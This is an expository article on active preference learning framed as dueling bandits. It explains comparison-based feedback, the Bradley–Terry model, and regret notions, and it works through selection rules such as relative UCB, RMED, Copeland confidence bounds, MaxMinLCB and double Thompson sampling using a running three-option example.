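# Choosing which options to show a person when learning their preferences: relative upper confidence bounds, Thompson sampling and information gain

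## What is being chosen, and what counts as choosing well?

Active preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns what a person wants by choosing which questions to ask. Usually, the system shows the person two options, such as two lists of search results, two robot movements or two chatbot answers, and asks which they prefer. It then uses the answer to update its estimate of the person's preferences and chooses the next two options. Each question is called a *query*, and the procedure that uses the answers so far to choose the next query is called a *selection rule*, or acquisition function.

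Much of the theory treats this task as a *dueling bandit* problem. In the ordinary bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a player repeatedly pulls one of several "arms" and receives a numerical payoff each time. In the dueling version, the player picks two arms and learns only which of them won. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that many applications have no sensible way to put a number on an option's quality, so a comparison is the best feedback available.

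### Why comparisons rather than scores

A score seems to give more information than a comparison. A mark out of ten distinguishes ten levels, while a comparison yields at most one bit, and subtracting one score from another gives a comparison anyway. If people compared things by scoring each one and subtracting, asking for scores could never do worse than asking for comparisons.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested that assumption in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each of seven experiments, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to score items or to compare them. They then converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets. When workers judged the areas of circles, 17% of the converted scores were wrong, against 6% of the direct comparisons. For the pitch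 of piano notes, the error rates were 29% and 20%. Elsewhere the gap was small (42% against 40% for counting spelling mistakes), and for advertising tag-lines the scores did slightly better (42% against 44%), although "error" there meant only that workers disagreed with one another, since no tag-line is objectively the best. Comparing was also quicker than scoring in all seven tasks, and took roughly 60% of the time or less in six of them, so people evidently do not compare items by scoring each one and subtracting.

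Most of those tasks had a right answer, but matters of taste do not. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to both rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories. Agreement among the experts, on a scale from 0 to 1 (Kendall's W), was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, and it was still higher with comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. The comparisons put the paintings in order, but only in arbitrary units, so the researchers needed the ratings on which the experts agreed to relate that order to marks from 1 to 5.

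The case for comparisons over ratings is good but incomplete. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published findings support comparisons, with one dissent. It also notes that a comparison requires the person to hold two items in mind, which is tiring with long texts or videos, while a rating may take a single click. But ratings tend to cluster at the top of the scale, where distinguishing items matters most. The paper describes a setting in which, for a fixed budget, asking for both kinds of answer works better than asking for either alone.

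*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that a comparison shows which of two things a person prefers but not by how much. Someone who must trade a corrected factual error in one place against better style in another needs to know how much. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm restricted to these ordinal answers can systematically find the language model that people would like best. The common workaround is to assume that the more reliably a person picks one option over another, the larger the difference in value. The Bradley–Terry model below makes this assumption precise.

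### Why the choice of pair matters

K options form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so fifty paintings form 1,225. Zhao and colleagues wanted five experts to judge every pair on five aspects in each of three categories, which would have taken 91,875 judgments. They used 612 pairs per category instead. In a check on proxy data, a ranking from that many pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all of them, so judging the other half would have changed the ranking very little.

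Which pairs go into the budget matters as well as how many. Shah and colleagues worked out how the best achievable error depends on the pattern of comparisons. With *d* options and *n* answers, the squared error grows in proportion to *d*²/*n* if the questions cover all pairs evenly. If the questions form a chain, so that each option meets only its neighbours in some fixed line, the error in the worst case grows at least as fast as *d*³/*n*. The intuition is that the system can relate the two ends of a chain only by adding up all the links between them, and the errors of the links add up too. In three experiments with 140 workers each, the all-pairs design did best and the chain did worst, as the theory predicts. (Showing more than two options at a time changes the error only by a constant factor, they also proved, provided the number stays small.)

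Shah and colleagues fixed their designs before collecting any answers. A selection rule can instead stop asking questions once their answers have become obvious. This is a large part of its appeal when every answer takes a person's time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents on people's comparisons of short video clips, estimated that the human feedback required would have to fall by several orders of magnitude for such training to be practical.

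### Preference probabilities and the Bradley–Terry model

The theory describes preferences by probabilities because people are not perfectly consistent and different users of one system want different things. The *preference probability* $p_{ij}$ is the chance that the person picks option *i* when the system shows *i* and *j*, so $p_{ij} + p_{ji} = 1$. By convention, $p_{ii} = 1/2$. Option *i* "beats" option *j* if $p_{ij} > 1/2$. The standard theory also assumes that these probabilities do not change over time or depend on which option appears on the left.

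Nothing so far connects one pair with another. The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, makes the connection by giving each option a hidden reward value $r_i$ and letting the preference probability depend only on the difference:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. If two options have equal rewards, the person picks either with probability 0.5. If option *i* is worth 2 and option *j* is worth 1, the difference is 1 and $p_{ij}$ is about 0.73, and if the difference is 2, $p_{ij}$ is about 0.88. The odds that the person picks *i* are $e$ raised to the difference. Adding 100 to every reward changes no probability, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), stresses this limit.

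The model replaces K(K − 1)/2 unknown probabilities with K rewards, so a system can make predictions about a pair it has never shown. The model also rules out some patterns that real preferences can have.

### Which option is best?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best option is the one with the highest reward. Without that model, there are three common definitions of "best".

One option beats another if the person picks it more than half the time when choosing between the two. A *Condorcet winner* beats every other option, and a *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of others. A *Borda winner* has the highest average probability of winning against the rest. The table shows three made-up options, with probabilities that follow a pattern from the lecture slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*. Each figure is the chance that the person picks the option in that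 row.

| Option | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average | Options beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Y | 0.49 | – | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Z | 0.49 | 0.05 | – | 0.27 | 0 |

X is the Condorcet winner, and therefore also the Copeland winner, but only by a very narrow margin. Y is the Borda winner by a wide margin. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards can produce this table, because in that model the option with the highest reward wins under all three definitions.

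A Condorcet winner may also fail to exist. The Stanford slides give the example of three groups of diners. One group ranks pepperoni over mushroom over Hawaiian, another ranks mushroom over Hawaiian over pepperoni, and the third ranks Hawaiian over pepperoni over mushroom. If the groups are equal in size, pepperoni beats mushroom, mushroom beats Hawaiian, and Hawaiian beats pepperoni, each by two to one. Each pizza beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners. Later work on dueling bandits often aims for a Copeland winner instead, because at least one always exists.

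Most dueling-bandit research looks for the Condorcet winner. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, give two reasons. First, users who see the Condorcet and Borda winners side by side will prefer the Condorcet winner, so how the two perform against the other options doesn't matter. Second, finding the Borda winner needs no special method, because it becomes an ordinary bandit problem if "pulling" an option means comparing it with a randomly chosen rival and counting a win as a payoff.

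The second reason is sound, but the first looks weak in a case like the table. If users currently have Z, a switch to Y pleases 95% of them and a switch to X pleases 51%. The system would also need about 10,000 comparisons of X with Y to reduce the standard error of the win rate to 0.005, half the gap between 0.51 and 0.50. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, use a more extreme case, in which the Condorcet winner beats every other option with probability 0.501, and concede in a footnote that a Borda winner may suit it better.

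### What a handful of answers can establish

Suppose a system is choosing which two of three options, A, B and C, to show a person next. It has already asked 42 questions. A beat B in 12 of 20 comparisons and beat C in 18 of 20. B and C have been compared only twice, and each won once.

The system needs more than the win rates, since one win in two is much weaker evidence than ten in twenty. A *posterior* captures this difference. It is a probability distribution over the possible preferences given the answers so far, computed by Bayes' rule from a *prior*, the distribution the system held before any answers. Suppose the system first treats every value of $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *w* wins and *l* losses for option *i*, the probability of each value becomes proportional to $p^{w}(1-p)^{l}$. This is the Beta(*w* + 1, *l* + 1) distribution, whose mean is (*w* + 1)/(*w*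 + *l* + 2). Wu and Liu use this update.

| Pair | Record | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the first option beats the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12–8 | Beta(13, 9) | 0.59 | 0.10 | 81% |
| A and C | 18–2 | Beta(19, 3) | 0.86 | 0.07 | over 99.9% |
| B and C | 1–1 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.22 | 50% |

A almost certainly beats C. A probably beats B, but there is about a one in five chance that B is better. The system knows almost nothing about how B compares with C.

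If the system treats each pair separately, as these Beta distributions do, it has almost no information about B against C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same answers also give an estimate for that pair. The odds of A over B are 12 to 8, or 1.5, and the odds of A over C are 18 to 2, or 9. Dividing the second by the first gives odds of 6 for B over C, a preference probability of about 0.86. The 1–1 record is only weak evidence against this, since two comparisons at that probability would split evenly about a quarter of the time. So whether B against C is an open question depends on whether one accepts the model. A system that uses the model keeps a posterior over the rewards themselves, which has no simple formula and has to be approximated.

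### Three aims

How good the next query is depends on how its answer will be used. Researchers measure success in three main ways, each suited to a different situation.

*Cumulative regret* counts the cost of the questions themselves. Suppose that there is a Condorcet winner, written with a star, and that at step *t* the system shows options *i* and *j*. Zoghi and colleagues define the regret of that comparison as the average advantage of the winner over the two options on show:

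$$r_t = \frac{(p_{*i} - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (p_{*j} - \tfrac{1}{2})}{2}$$

The cumulative regret is the sum of $r_t$ over all comparisons. In the example, suppose the true values, which the system has no access to, are $p_{AB} = 0.6$ and $p_{AC} = 0.9$. A's advantage is then 0.1 over B, 0.4 over C and zero over itself. Each comparison of A with B adds 0.05 to the regret, A with C adds 0.2, and B with C adds 0.25. The cumulative regret after the 42 comparisons so far is 20 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.25 = 5.5, of which 4 comes from comparing A with C.

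Low cumulative regret is the right aim when the person has to use whatever the system shows. When a search engine tests two ranking methods on its visitors, they get worse results each time it shows a poor ranking. The Stanford slides mention tuning an exoskeleton's gait, where someone must walk in every setting tested, and choosing a drug dose, where a bad option can do harm. By this measure the ideal query is A against A, which adds no regret but provides no new information. In practice, this means the system has stopped comparing options and simply serves A.

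Busa-Fekete and colleagues define a stricter version, *strong* regret, by the worse of the two options shown, and a looser version, *weak* regret, by the better. Weak regret suits cases in which the person can keep the option they prefer and ignore the other. Showing A with B adds no weak regret.

*Simple regret* depends only on the option that the system recommends after the last question, not on the options it showed along the way. In the example it is 0 if the system recommends A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C. Comparing B with C uses up one answer, just like any other comparison. Minimizing simple regret is the natural aim when a testing phase comes before a single decision. In another example from the Stanford slides, a studio that wants realistic computer-generated fire can show reviewers any number of ugly flames, because only the last version reaches the screen. Researchers call this setting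 "pure exploration".

Simple regret presupposes that the comparisons will end at some point. Zoghi and colleagues argue that in practice nobody knows in advance how many comparisons it will take to find the best option, so they prefer methods that keep cumulative regret low at every point in time. Their argument is persuasive for a search engine that runs indefinitely, but less so when someone has bought a fixed number of answers from paid annotators.

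The remaining aim is *an accurate estimate of the whole reward*, meaning the reward of every option and not just the best. One common measure of error is the squared difference between estimated and true rewards, summed over the options, after a convention such as setting the average reward to zero has fixed the arbitrary constant. Whether B or C comes second matters for this aim, though it hardly matters for a recommendation. The main case is the *reward model*, which developers train on comparisons to predict how much a person would value an output, and then use as the target when they train a language model. Such training can exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of producing better answers, as Liu and colleagues explain, so errors about mediocre outputs can do damage even if the reward model correctly identifies the best ones.

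### Which pair next?

The system has 42 answers and may ask one more question. Comparing A with B again could help resolve the only serious doubt about which option is best and would add little regret, but that pair already has 20 answers. B and C have been compared least, but both are probably worse than A. A would almost certainly beat C, as it has 18 times already. The three families of selection rule choose among these comparisons in different ways.

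*Relative upper confidence bounds* (RUCB), the method of Zoghi and colleagues, uses deliberately optimistic estimates of the preference probabilities to pick an option that could still be the best, then pairs it with the rival that has the best chance of beating it on equally optimistic estimates. *Thompson sampling* draws one set of preferences at random from the posterior and chooses options as if it were true. Greedy maximisation of *information gain*, presented in the elicitation chapter of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, picks the query whose answer should on average most reduce uncertainty about the rewards. It therefore favours questions whose answers the system cannot predict but the person can give clearly.

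## How does relative UCB choose a pair?

Relative UCB adapts a rule for ordinary bandits called *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. A player who has pulled one slot machine a hundred times and another only twice knows the first machine's average payoff much better than the second's. Under UCB, the player adds a bonus to each machine's observed average, larger for machines with fewer pulls, and plays the machine with the highest total. Researchers call this principle optimism under uncertainty. The player either chooses a good machine or does not keep returning to a bad one for long, because further pulls shrink the bonus and bring the total down towards the machine's true average.

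RUCB chooses a champion first and then an opponent, and it uses the bonus differently in each stage. Optimism alone is not enough to choose both, because the system would learn nothing from comparing its favourite option with itself.

### The rule, line by line

The system keeps a table of wins, in which $w_{ij}$ is the number of times option *i* has beaten option *j*, and $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ is the number of times the two have met. In the 2013 version by Zoghi and colleagues, RUCB goes through these steps before comparison number *t*:

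1. For every pair, compute an upper bound on the preference probability by adding a bonus to the observed win rate, and set $u_{ii} = 1/2$:

$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$

2. Put every option in a pool of possible champions, then remove option *i* if $u_{ij} < 1/2$ for any *j*.
3. Pick the champion *c* at random from the pool, or from all the options if the pool is empty.
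4. Pick as opponent the option *d* with the highest upper bound against the champion, $u_{dc}$.
5. Show *c* and *d*, and add the result to the table.

The constant α, which must be greater than 1/2, sets the size of the bonus. The bonus grows slowly with *t* and shrinks as a pair is compared more often, so the estimate for a pair that isn't shown gradually becomes uncertain again. If the questions stop, RUCB recommends the option that beats the most others on the observed win rates.

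In the running example, the system is about to ask its 43rd question, so *t* = 43. With α = 0.51, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments, α ln *t* is about 1.92. A against B and A against C have 20 answers each, so the bonus for each pair is 0.31. B against C has only two answers, so its bonus is 0.98. Each figure below is the upper bound for the option in that row.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C |
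|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.48 |
| C | 0.41 | 1.48 | 0.50 |

(A figure above 1 cannot be a probability. It means only that the data do not yet rule anything out at the top end.)

C leaves the pool because even its optimistic figure against A is below 1/2. A and B stay, and RUCB picks one of them at random as champion. If it picks A, it pairs A with B, which has the highest figure in A's column (0.71). If it picks B, it pairs B with C, which has the highest figure in B's column (1.48).

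So an option that RUCB has already excluded as champion can still appear on screen, and here there is an even chance that it will. Showing B with C adds five times as much regret as showing A with B. RUCB can still choose B and C because it treats every pair separately. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B's and C's results against A suggest that B would beat C about 86% of the time, but RUCB doesn't use those results to compare B with C. It usually stops showing this pair soon. If B won the next three comparisons with C, C's upper bound against B would fall to about 0.82, below A's 0.91, and B's next opponent would be A.

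### Optimism for the champion, pessimism for the match

An option enters the pool if, on the figures most favourable to it, it could beat every other option. Only clear evidence can keep it out, so the true best option stays in the pool even if it loses some early comparisons by chance. The opponent stage uses the figures most favourable to the challengers, which are the least favourable to the champion. If B's chance of beating A could be as high as 0.71, A's chance of beating B could be as low as 0.29.

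Without the switch, RUCB would choose the opponent against which the champion's own upper bound was lowest. A's upper bounds are 0.91 against B, 1.21 against C and 0.50 against itself, so RUCB would pair A with itself, even though there is still a one in five chance that B is better. The person's answer would provide no information, and the same thing would happen the next time A was champion. Under the actual rule, A is paired with itself only when no other option's upper bound against it exceeds 1/2.

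If B keeps winning 40% of its comparisons with A, its upper bound drops below 1/2 only after about 300 of them. The system then shows A alone. But ln *t* keeps growing, so B's upper bound eventually rises back to 1/2 and the system tests B again. These checks never stop, but they become very rare because the required number of A–B comparisons grows logarithmically. The total has to reach about 350 by question 1,000, 470 by question 10,000 and 700 by question one million.

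### Why wrong pairs become rare

The proof by Zoghi and colleagues turns that pattern into a guarantee for every pair except the best option paired with itself. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that a win rate after *n* comparisons differs from the true probability by more than *a* is at most $2e^{-2na^2}$. Substituting the bonus for *a* cancels the *n* and leaves $2t^{-2\alpha}$. Since *n* could be any number up to *t*, the proof adds this bound up over all those values, which gives roughly $2t^{1-2\alpha}$. The total shrinks to zero as *t* grows only if α is greater than 1/2, hence the condition on α.

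Each pair therefore has a confidence interval from $l_{ij} = 1 - u_{ji}$ to $u_{ij}$. For any small δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that all these intervals contain the true probabilities at every step after time *C*(δ).

Now write $\Delta_i = p_{*i} - 1/2$ for the gap between option *i* and the Condorcet winner, and suppose that after this time RUCB shows two inferior options, with *i* as champion and *j* as opponent. Two things must be true:

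- Option *i* was in the pool, so $u_{ij} \geq 1/2$.
- Option *j* had a higher upper bound against *i* than the Condorcet winner had, so $u_{ji} \geq p_{*i} = 1/2 + \Delta_i$, and therefore $l_{ij} \leq 1/2 - \Delta_i$.

The interval for this pair must then be at least $\Delta_i$ wide. But its width is $2\sqrt{\alpha \ln t / n_{ij}}$, which falls below $\Delta_i$ once the pair has met more than $4\alpha \ln t / \Delta_i^2$ times. After that, RUCB cannot choose the pair in this order. Either option might have been the champion, so the smaller of the two gaps sets the limit. (If one of the two is the Condorcet winner, the other option's gap sets it.)

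Multiplying each limit by the regret of showing that pair gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every *t*,

$$R_t \leq C(\delta)\,\Delta_{\max} + \sum_{i<j} \frac{4\alpha}{\min(\Delta_i^2, \Delta_j^2)} \cdot \frac{\Delta_i + \Delta_j}{2} \, \ln t$$

In the example, the limits are 204 ln *t* comparisons for A with B, 13 ln *t* for A with C and 204 ln *t* for B with C, and the regret term is about 64 ln *t*. After 1,000 questions the term reaches 440, whereas a system that showed B with C every time would have a regret of only 250. The bound describes how regret grows in the long run and is almost no guide to its size after a realistic number of questions. Four fifths of the regret term comes from B with C, but RUCB would show that pair fewer than 20 times in the first 1,000 questions if the win rates stay close to the true probabilities and B beats C 86% of the time.

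The waiting time *C*(δ) is a bigger problem:

$$C(\delta) = \left(\frac{(4\alpha - 1)K^2}{(2\alpha - 1)\,\delta}\right)^{1/(2\alpha - 1)}$$

For three options and δ = 0.05, this is about 7 comparisons if α = 2, and 540 if α = 1. At α = 0.51, the setting used in the experiments, the exponent is 50 and the number of comparisons is about $10^{198}$, so the guarantee never takes effect. A larger α makes the guarantee take effect sooner, but the rule learns more slowly. At α = 2, for example, C would still be in the pool after losing 18 of 20 comparisons to A. The theorem therefore does not explain RUCB's good performance at α = 0.51, which is an experimental finding.

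### From pairs to options

The regret bound adds up a term for every pair, so it grows with the square of the number of options, K. With 64 options there are 2,016 pairs, but the best option has only 63 rivals to beat. This suggests that the square is avoidable, even though the table of preference probabilities contains about K²/2 independent numbers.

In their 2014 version, Zoghi and colleagues slightly changed how RUCB chooses the champion, which reduced the bound from order K² log *T* to order K log *T*, where *T* is the total number of comparisons. When only one option remains in the pool, RUCB marks it as the hypothesised best. That option then becomes champion half the time, while the others in the pool share the other half. The marked option loses its mark as soon as one of its upper bounds drops below 1/2. The new bound grows with the number of options at the same rate as for an ordinary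 bandit, which Zoghi and colleagues call surprising.

The change matters more for the proof than for the behaviour of the rule. In the example there are two options in the pool, so each has an even chance with or without the mark. When Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, ran both versions, they found that the two performed about equally well. (Relative confidence sampling, a hybrid, chooses the champion by Thompson sampling instead and keeps RUCB's second stage.)

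### The search-ranking experiment

Zoghi and colleagues tested the 2013 version on choosing a ranking method for a search engine. Their data came from LETOR NP2004, a public collection of queries and documents with human judgments of relevance. They treated each of 64 features in the data, such as PageRank, as a separate ranking method. A search engine can compare two methods by *interleaving* their results into one list and counting clicks on the documents that each contributed.

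A statistical model of clicking behaviour generated the clicks from the relevance judgments, so no real users took part. The researchers ran 4,000 interleaved comparisons for every pair of methods to estimate the preference probabilities, then used those probabilities to draw every later "answer" at random. They took random subsets of 16, 32 and 64 methods and ran each selection rule 100 times, for up to 4.5 million comparisons.

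The main competitor was Condorcet SAVAGE, which compares random pairs and drops an option once another has beaten it by a wide margin. RUCB ended with a fifth to a tenth as much regret, and it reached higher accuracy in about a fifth of the time. Its lead was even larger over Beat the Mean, an older method that scores each option against the average of the rest. Unlike RUCB, both competitors needed the number of comparisons to be set in advance.

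This is strong evidence that RUCB wastes fewer comparisons than random pairing with elimination. It is weaker evidence about people, because the simulated answers follow fixed probabilities, exactly as the theory assumes. The simulations also use far more comparisons than one person can provide. A busy search engine can collect millions, but someone adjusting a device or judging paragraphs will answer a few dozen questions. In the running example, RUCB would need to compare A and B about 300 times to exclude B, which loses to A 60% of the time.

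### How few comparisons could be enough?

No selection rule could do much better on that particular pair. Komiyama and colleagues worked out the smallest regret that any rule can achieve in the long run, provided that the rule works reasonably well on every problem with a Condorcet winner. Their argument is that, to rule out option *i*, a system needs to see *i* lose often enough to some option *j* that beats it. The number of comparisons required is about $\ln T / d(p_{ij}, 1/2)$, where

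$$d(p, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how quickly a run of answers with probability *p* becomes distinguishable from one with probability *q*. With *q* = 1/2, the question is how soon a biased coin stops looking like a fair one. A system can choose the cheapest opponent for each option, so the lower bound on expected regret is

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{\ln T} \;\geq\; \sum_{i \neq *} \; \min_{j \text{ beats } i} \; \frac{\Delta_i + \Delta_j}{2\,d(p_{ij}, 1/2)}$$

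The sum is over options, not pairs. The same lower bound holds even if the options are known in advance to have a consistent order from best to worst, so knowing this does not help in the long run.

In the example, ruling out B takes about 50 ln *T* comparisons with A and adds 2.5 ln *T* to the regret. Ruling out C takes 2.7 ln *T* comparisons with A and adds 0.5 ln *T*. (This assumes that B beats C 86% of the time, in which case ruling out C by comparing it with B would add more regret.) The minimum regret is therefore about 3 ln *T*, against the 64 ln *t* in the upper bound for RUCB. Most of that difference arises because the proof overestimates RUCB's regret. RUCB stops comparing A with B after about 51 ln *t* comparisons, almost exactly the minimum number needed, and wastes comparisons mainly on pairs such as B with C.

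Komiyama and colleagues built a rule to avoid that waste, called *relative minimum empirical divergence* (RMED). For each option, it adds up the evidence that the option is not the Condorcet winner:

$$I_i = \sum_{j:\, \hat{p}_{ij} \leq 1/2} n_{ij}\, d(\hat{p}_{ij}, 1/2)$$

Here $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the observed win rate, and the sum covers only the rivals that *i* has failed to beat so far. An option stays a candidate while its total exceeds the lowest total by no more than ln *t* plus a constant that depends on the number of options. The simplest version, RMED1, goes through the candidates in turn and usually compares each with the current leader.

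After 42 answers, A's total is 0, B's is 0.4 and C's is 7.4. With the constant that the researchers used in their experiments, the threshold is about 4.7, so C drops out and A and B stay. RMED1 then shows A with A, which adds no regret, and B with A. It doesn't show B with C, the pair that RUCB would choose half the time.

Comparing an option with a rival other than the leader sometimes rules it out with less regret. In one of the paper's artificial examples, one option beats each of three others 60% of the time, while those three beat one another in a circle, each with 90% probability. Ruling out one of the three by comparing it with the winner adds 2.5 ln *T* of regret. Comparing it with the rival that beats it 90% of the time adds about a ninth of that, because it takes far fewer answers. A second version, RMED2, estimates as it runs which opponent would rule out each option with the least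 regret. The paper proves that a variant of RMED2, which needs to know *T* in advance, reaches the lower bound exactly. It was the first dueling-bandit method with such a proof.

In simulations with search rankers, an arithmetic sequence of options and the preferences of 5,000 people among 16 kinds of sushi, RMED1 had less than half the regret of RUCB, the best of the older methods. RMED1 lost this advantage on the circular example, where RMED2 did much better. The circular case looks unusual in practice. For a set of 16 search rankers, choosing the ideal opponent instead of the winner would have reduced regret by less than 1.2% on average.

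### When no option beats all the others

RUCB and RMED assume that a Condorcet winner exists. Without one, every option loses to some rival, and after enough answers its upper bound against that rival falls below 1/2. RUCB's pool then empties, so it picks champions at random. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues ran RUCB on five search rankers, none of which beat all four others, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of comparisons.

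Their replacement, *Copeland confidence bound* (CCB), looks for a Copeland winner instead. It uses the same upper bounds as RUCB but counts how many rivals each option could beat according to those bounds, and it normally takes the champion from the options with the highest count. For the opponent, CCB considers only rivals whose confidence interval against the champion still includes 1/2, since a settled pair cannot change the count. It picks the one with the highest upper bound against the champion. In the running example, A could beat two rivals, B two and C one, so CCB chooses the same pairs as RUCB, either A with B or B with C.

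For each option, CCB also keeps a shortlist of opponents that have clearly beaten it, and often draws the opponent from that list. An option that loses to more rivals than a Copeland winner does cannot be a Copeland winner, so CCB can rule it out by comparing it with a few strong opponents instead of all of them. This reduces the regret bound to order K² + K log *T* when Copeland winners are few and lose to few rivals. The best earlier bound without a Condorcet winner was of order K² log *T*. On the five rankers, CCB had the lowest regret of the six methods tested.

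The remaining K² term can still make up most of the regret. The paper gives the example of Bing, which ran 200 experiments at once. With 200 options, K log *T* would still be smaller than K² after as many comparisons as there have been nanoseconds since the universe began. When K is this large, the paper offers a second method, *scalable Copeland bandits*, with regret of order K log K log *T*. It compares each option with randomly chosen rivals until each match has a clear winner. This wastes answers when two mediocre options are nearly equal.

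### Options with features

All these methods keep a separate record for every pair. This becomes impossible when the options are, say, all the possible settings of a machine, because the same pair might never come up twice. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) describes each option *x* by a list of numbers called features. It assumes that an option's reward is a reasonably smooth function of its features and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. A *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two options are, lets each answer also inform the estimates for similar options.

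From the answers so far, their method computes an estimated difference in reward between any two options, $h_t(x, x')$, and a measure of uncertainty about it, $\sigma_t(x, x')$. The formula for the uncertainty has the same form as the standard deviation in a Gaussian process, a common way of putting a probability distribution over unknown functions. Together they give a lower confidence bound on the chance that a person prefers *x* to *x′*:

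$$\mathrm{LCB}_t(x, x') = s\big(h_t(x, x')\big) - \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x, x')$$

where *s* is the logistic function and $\beta_t$ sets the level of confidence. The selection rule, MaxMinLCB, chooses the pair

$$x_t = \arg\max_{x \in M_t} \; \min_{x' \in M_t} \mathrm{LCB}_t(x, x'), \qquad x'_t = \arg\min_{x' \in M_t} \mathrm{LCB}_t(x_t, x')$$

$M_t$ is the set of options whose upper bound is at least 1/2 against every other, which is the same as RUCB's pool. The opponent is the option that makes the champion's lower bound as small as possible. RUCB's second stage uses the same rule, since the lower bound for one option is 1 minus the upper bound for the other. RUCB picks the champion at random from the pool, while MaxMinLCB picks the one whose smallest lower bound against the others is largest. MaxMinLCB also draws the opponent from the pool, so an excluded option can no longer appear.

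The intervals from the running example can replace the kernel estimates to illustrate the effect. A's lowest plausible chance of winning is 0.29, against B, and B's is 0.09, against A. A therefore becomes champion and is paired with B every time.

MaxMinLCB guarantees regret of order $\gamma_T \sqrt{T}$, where $\gamma_T$ depends on how complicated the reward function may be. This bound grows faster than log *T*, but a logarithmic bound that divides by the gaps would be useless here, because a continuous range contains options arbitrarily close to the best, so the gaps can be arbitrarily small.

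Pásztor and colleagues compared six selection rules, all with the same confidence intervals, on seven mathematical test functions and on restaurant recommendations. The restaurant data came from Yelp and covered 275 restaurants and 20 users, with missing ratings estimated. After 2,000 comparisons, MaxMinLCB had an average regret of 175 on the Yelp task against 214 for the kernel version of RUCB, and 56 against 84 on the Ackley function, which has many local peaks. RUCB did better on the smooth Matyas function, with 106 against 125. Among all six rules, MaxMinLCB had the lowest average regret on four of the eight tasks, mostly the rugged ones. On the other four, it had higher regret than MultiSBM, an older rule that keeps a recent option as its reference and pairs it with an optimistic challenger. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that MaxMinLCB consistently outperforms the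 alternatives.

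## How does Thompson sampling choose a pair?

Thompson sampling explores through random draws, whereas an upper-confidence rule adds a bonus. With slot machines that either pay out or don't, the player keeps a Beta distribution over each machine's chance of paying out, draws one value from each distribution, and plays the machine with the highest value. The chance that the player picks a machine therefore equals the chance that it is the best one, given the results so far. A machine that has paid out in 12 of 20 plays has the distribution Beta(13, 9), and one that has paid out in one of two plays has Beta(2, 2). The second machine has the worse record, but the value drawn for it is higher about 37% of the time because its distribution is so wide. W. R. Thompson proposed the rule in 1933. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, proved that with payoffs of this kind its regret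 grows as slowly in the long run as any rule's can.

### Why one draw is not enough

When the feedback consists of comparisons, a draw from the posterior is a full set of preference probabilities. If the system treated them as true, it would pair the best option with itself to avoid regret, and so would never learn anything. This problem doesn't arise with slot machines, because every pull gives some information about the machine.

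Banning comparisons of an option with itself also fails, because the regret then never stops growing. In the running example, once A is clearly the best option, each further comparison of A with B adds 0.05 to the regret, or 50 for every thousand questions. Wu and Liu conclude that a good rule must be able to compare the winner with itself without getting stuck comparing an inferior option with itself.

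### Double Thompson sampling

Their method, *double Thompson sampling* (D-TS), draws from the posterior twice, once for each option in the pair. If the evidence is clear, the two draws usually agree and the system shows the same option twice. If there is still doubt, they often disagree and the system shows two different options. The steps are:

1. Compute RUCB's upper bounds $u_{ij}$ and count how many rivals each option could beat according to them. Keep only the options with the highest count as possible champions.
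2. For every pair, draw a preference probability $\theta_{ij}$ from Beta($w_{ij}$ + 1, $w_{ji}$ + 1), where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times *i* has beaten *j*.
3. Pick as champion *c* the remaining option that beats the most rivals in this draw, and break ties at random.
4. Draw a new value $\theta_{ic}$ for each option against the champion, and give the champion itself exactly 1/2.
5. Pick as opponent the option with the highest new value, leaving out any option that has almost certainly beaten the champion (its lower bound against the champion is above 1/2).
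6. Show the pair and record the winner.

In the running example, A and B could each beat two rivals and C only one, so C cannot be champion. The first draw puts A above B with probability 0.81. A is then champion, because it almost certainly beats C too. In the other 19% of draws, B beats A. In half of those, B also beats C and becomes champion. In the other half, C beats B, so every option has one win and the system picks A or B at random. Overall, A is champion 86% of the time.

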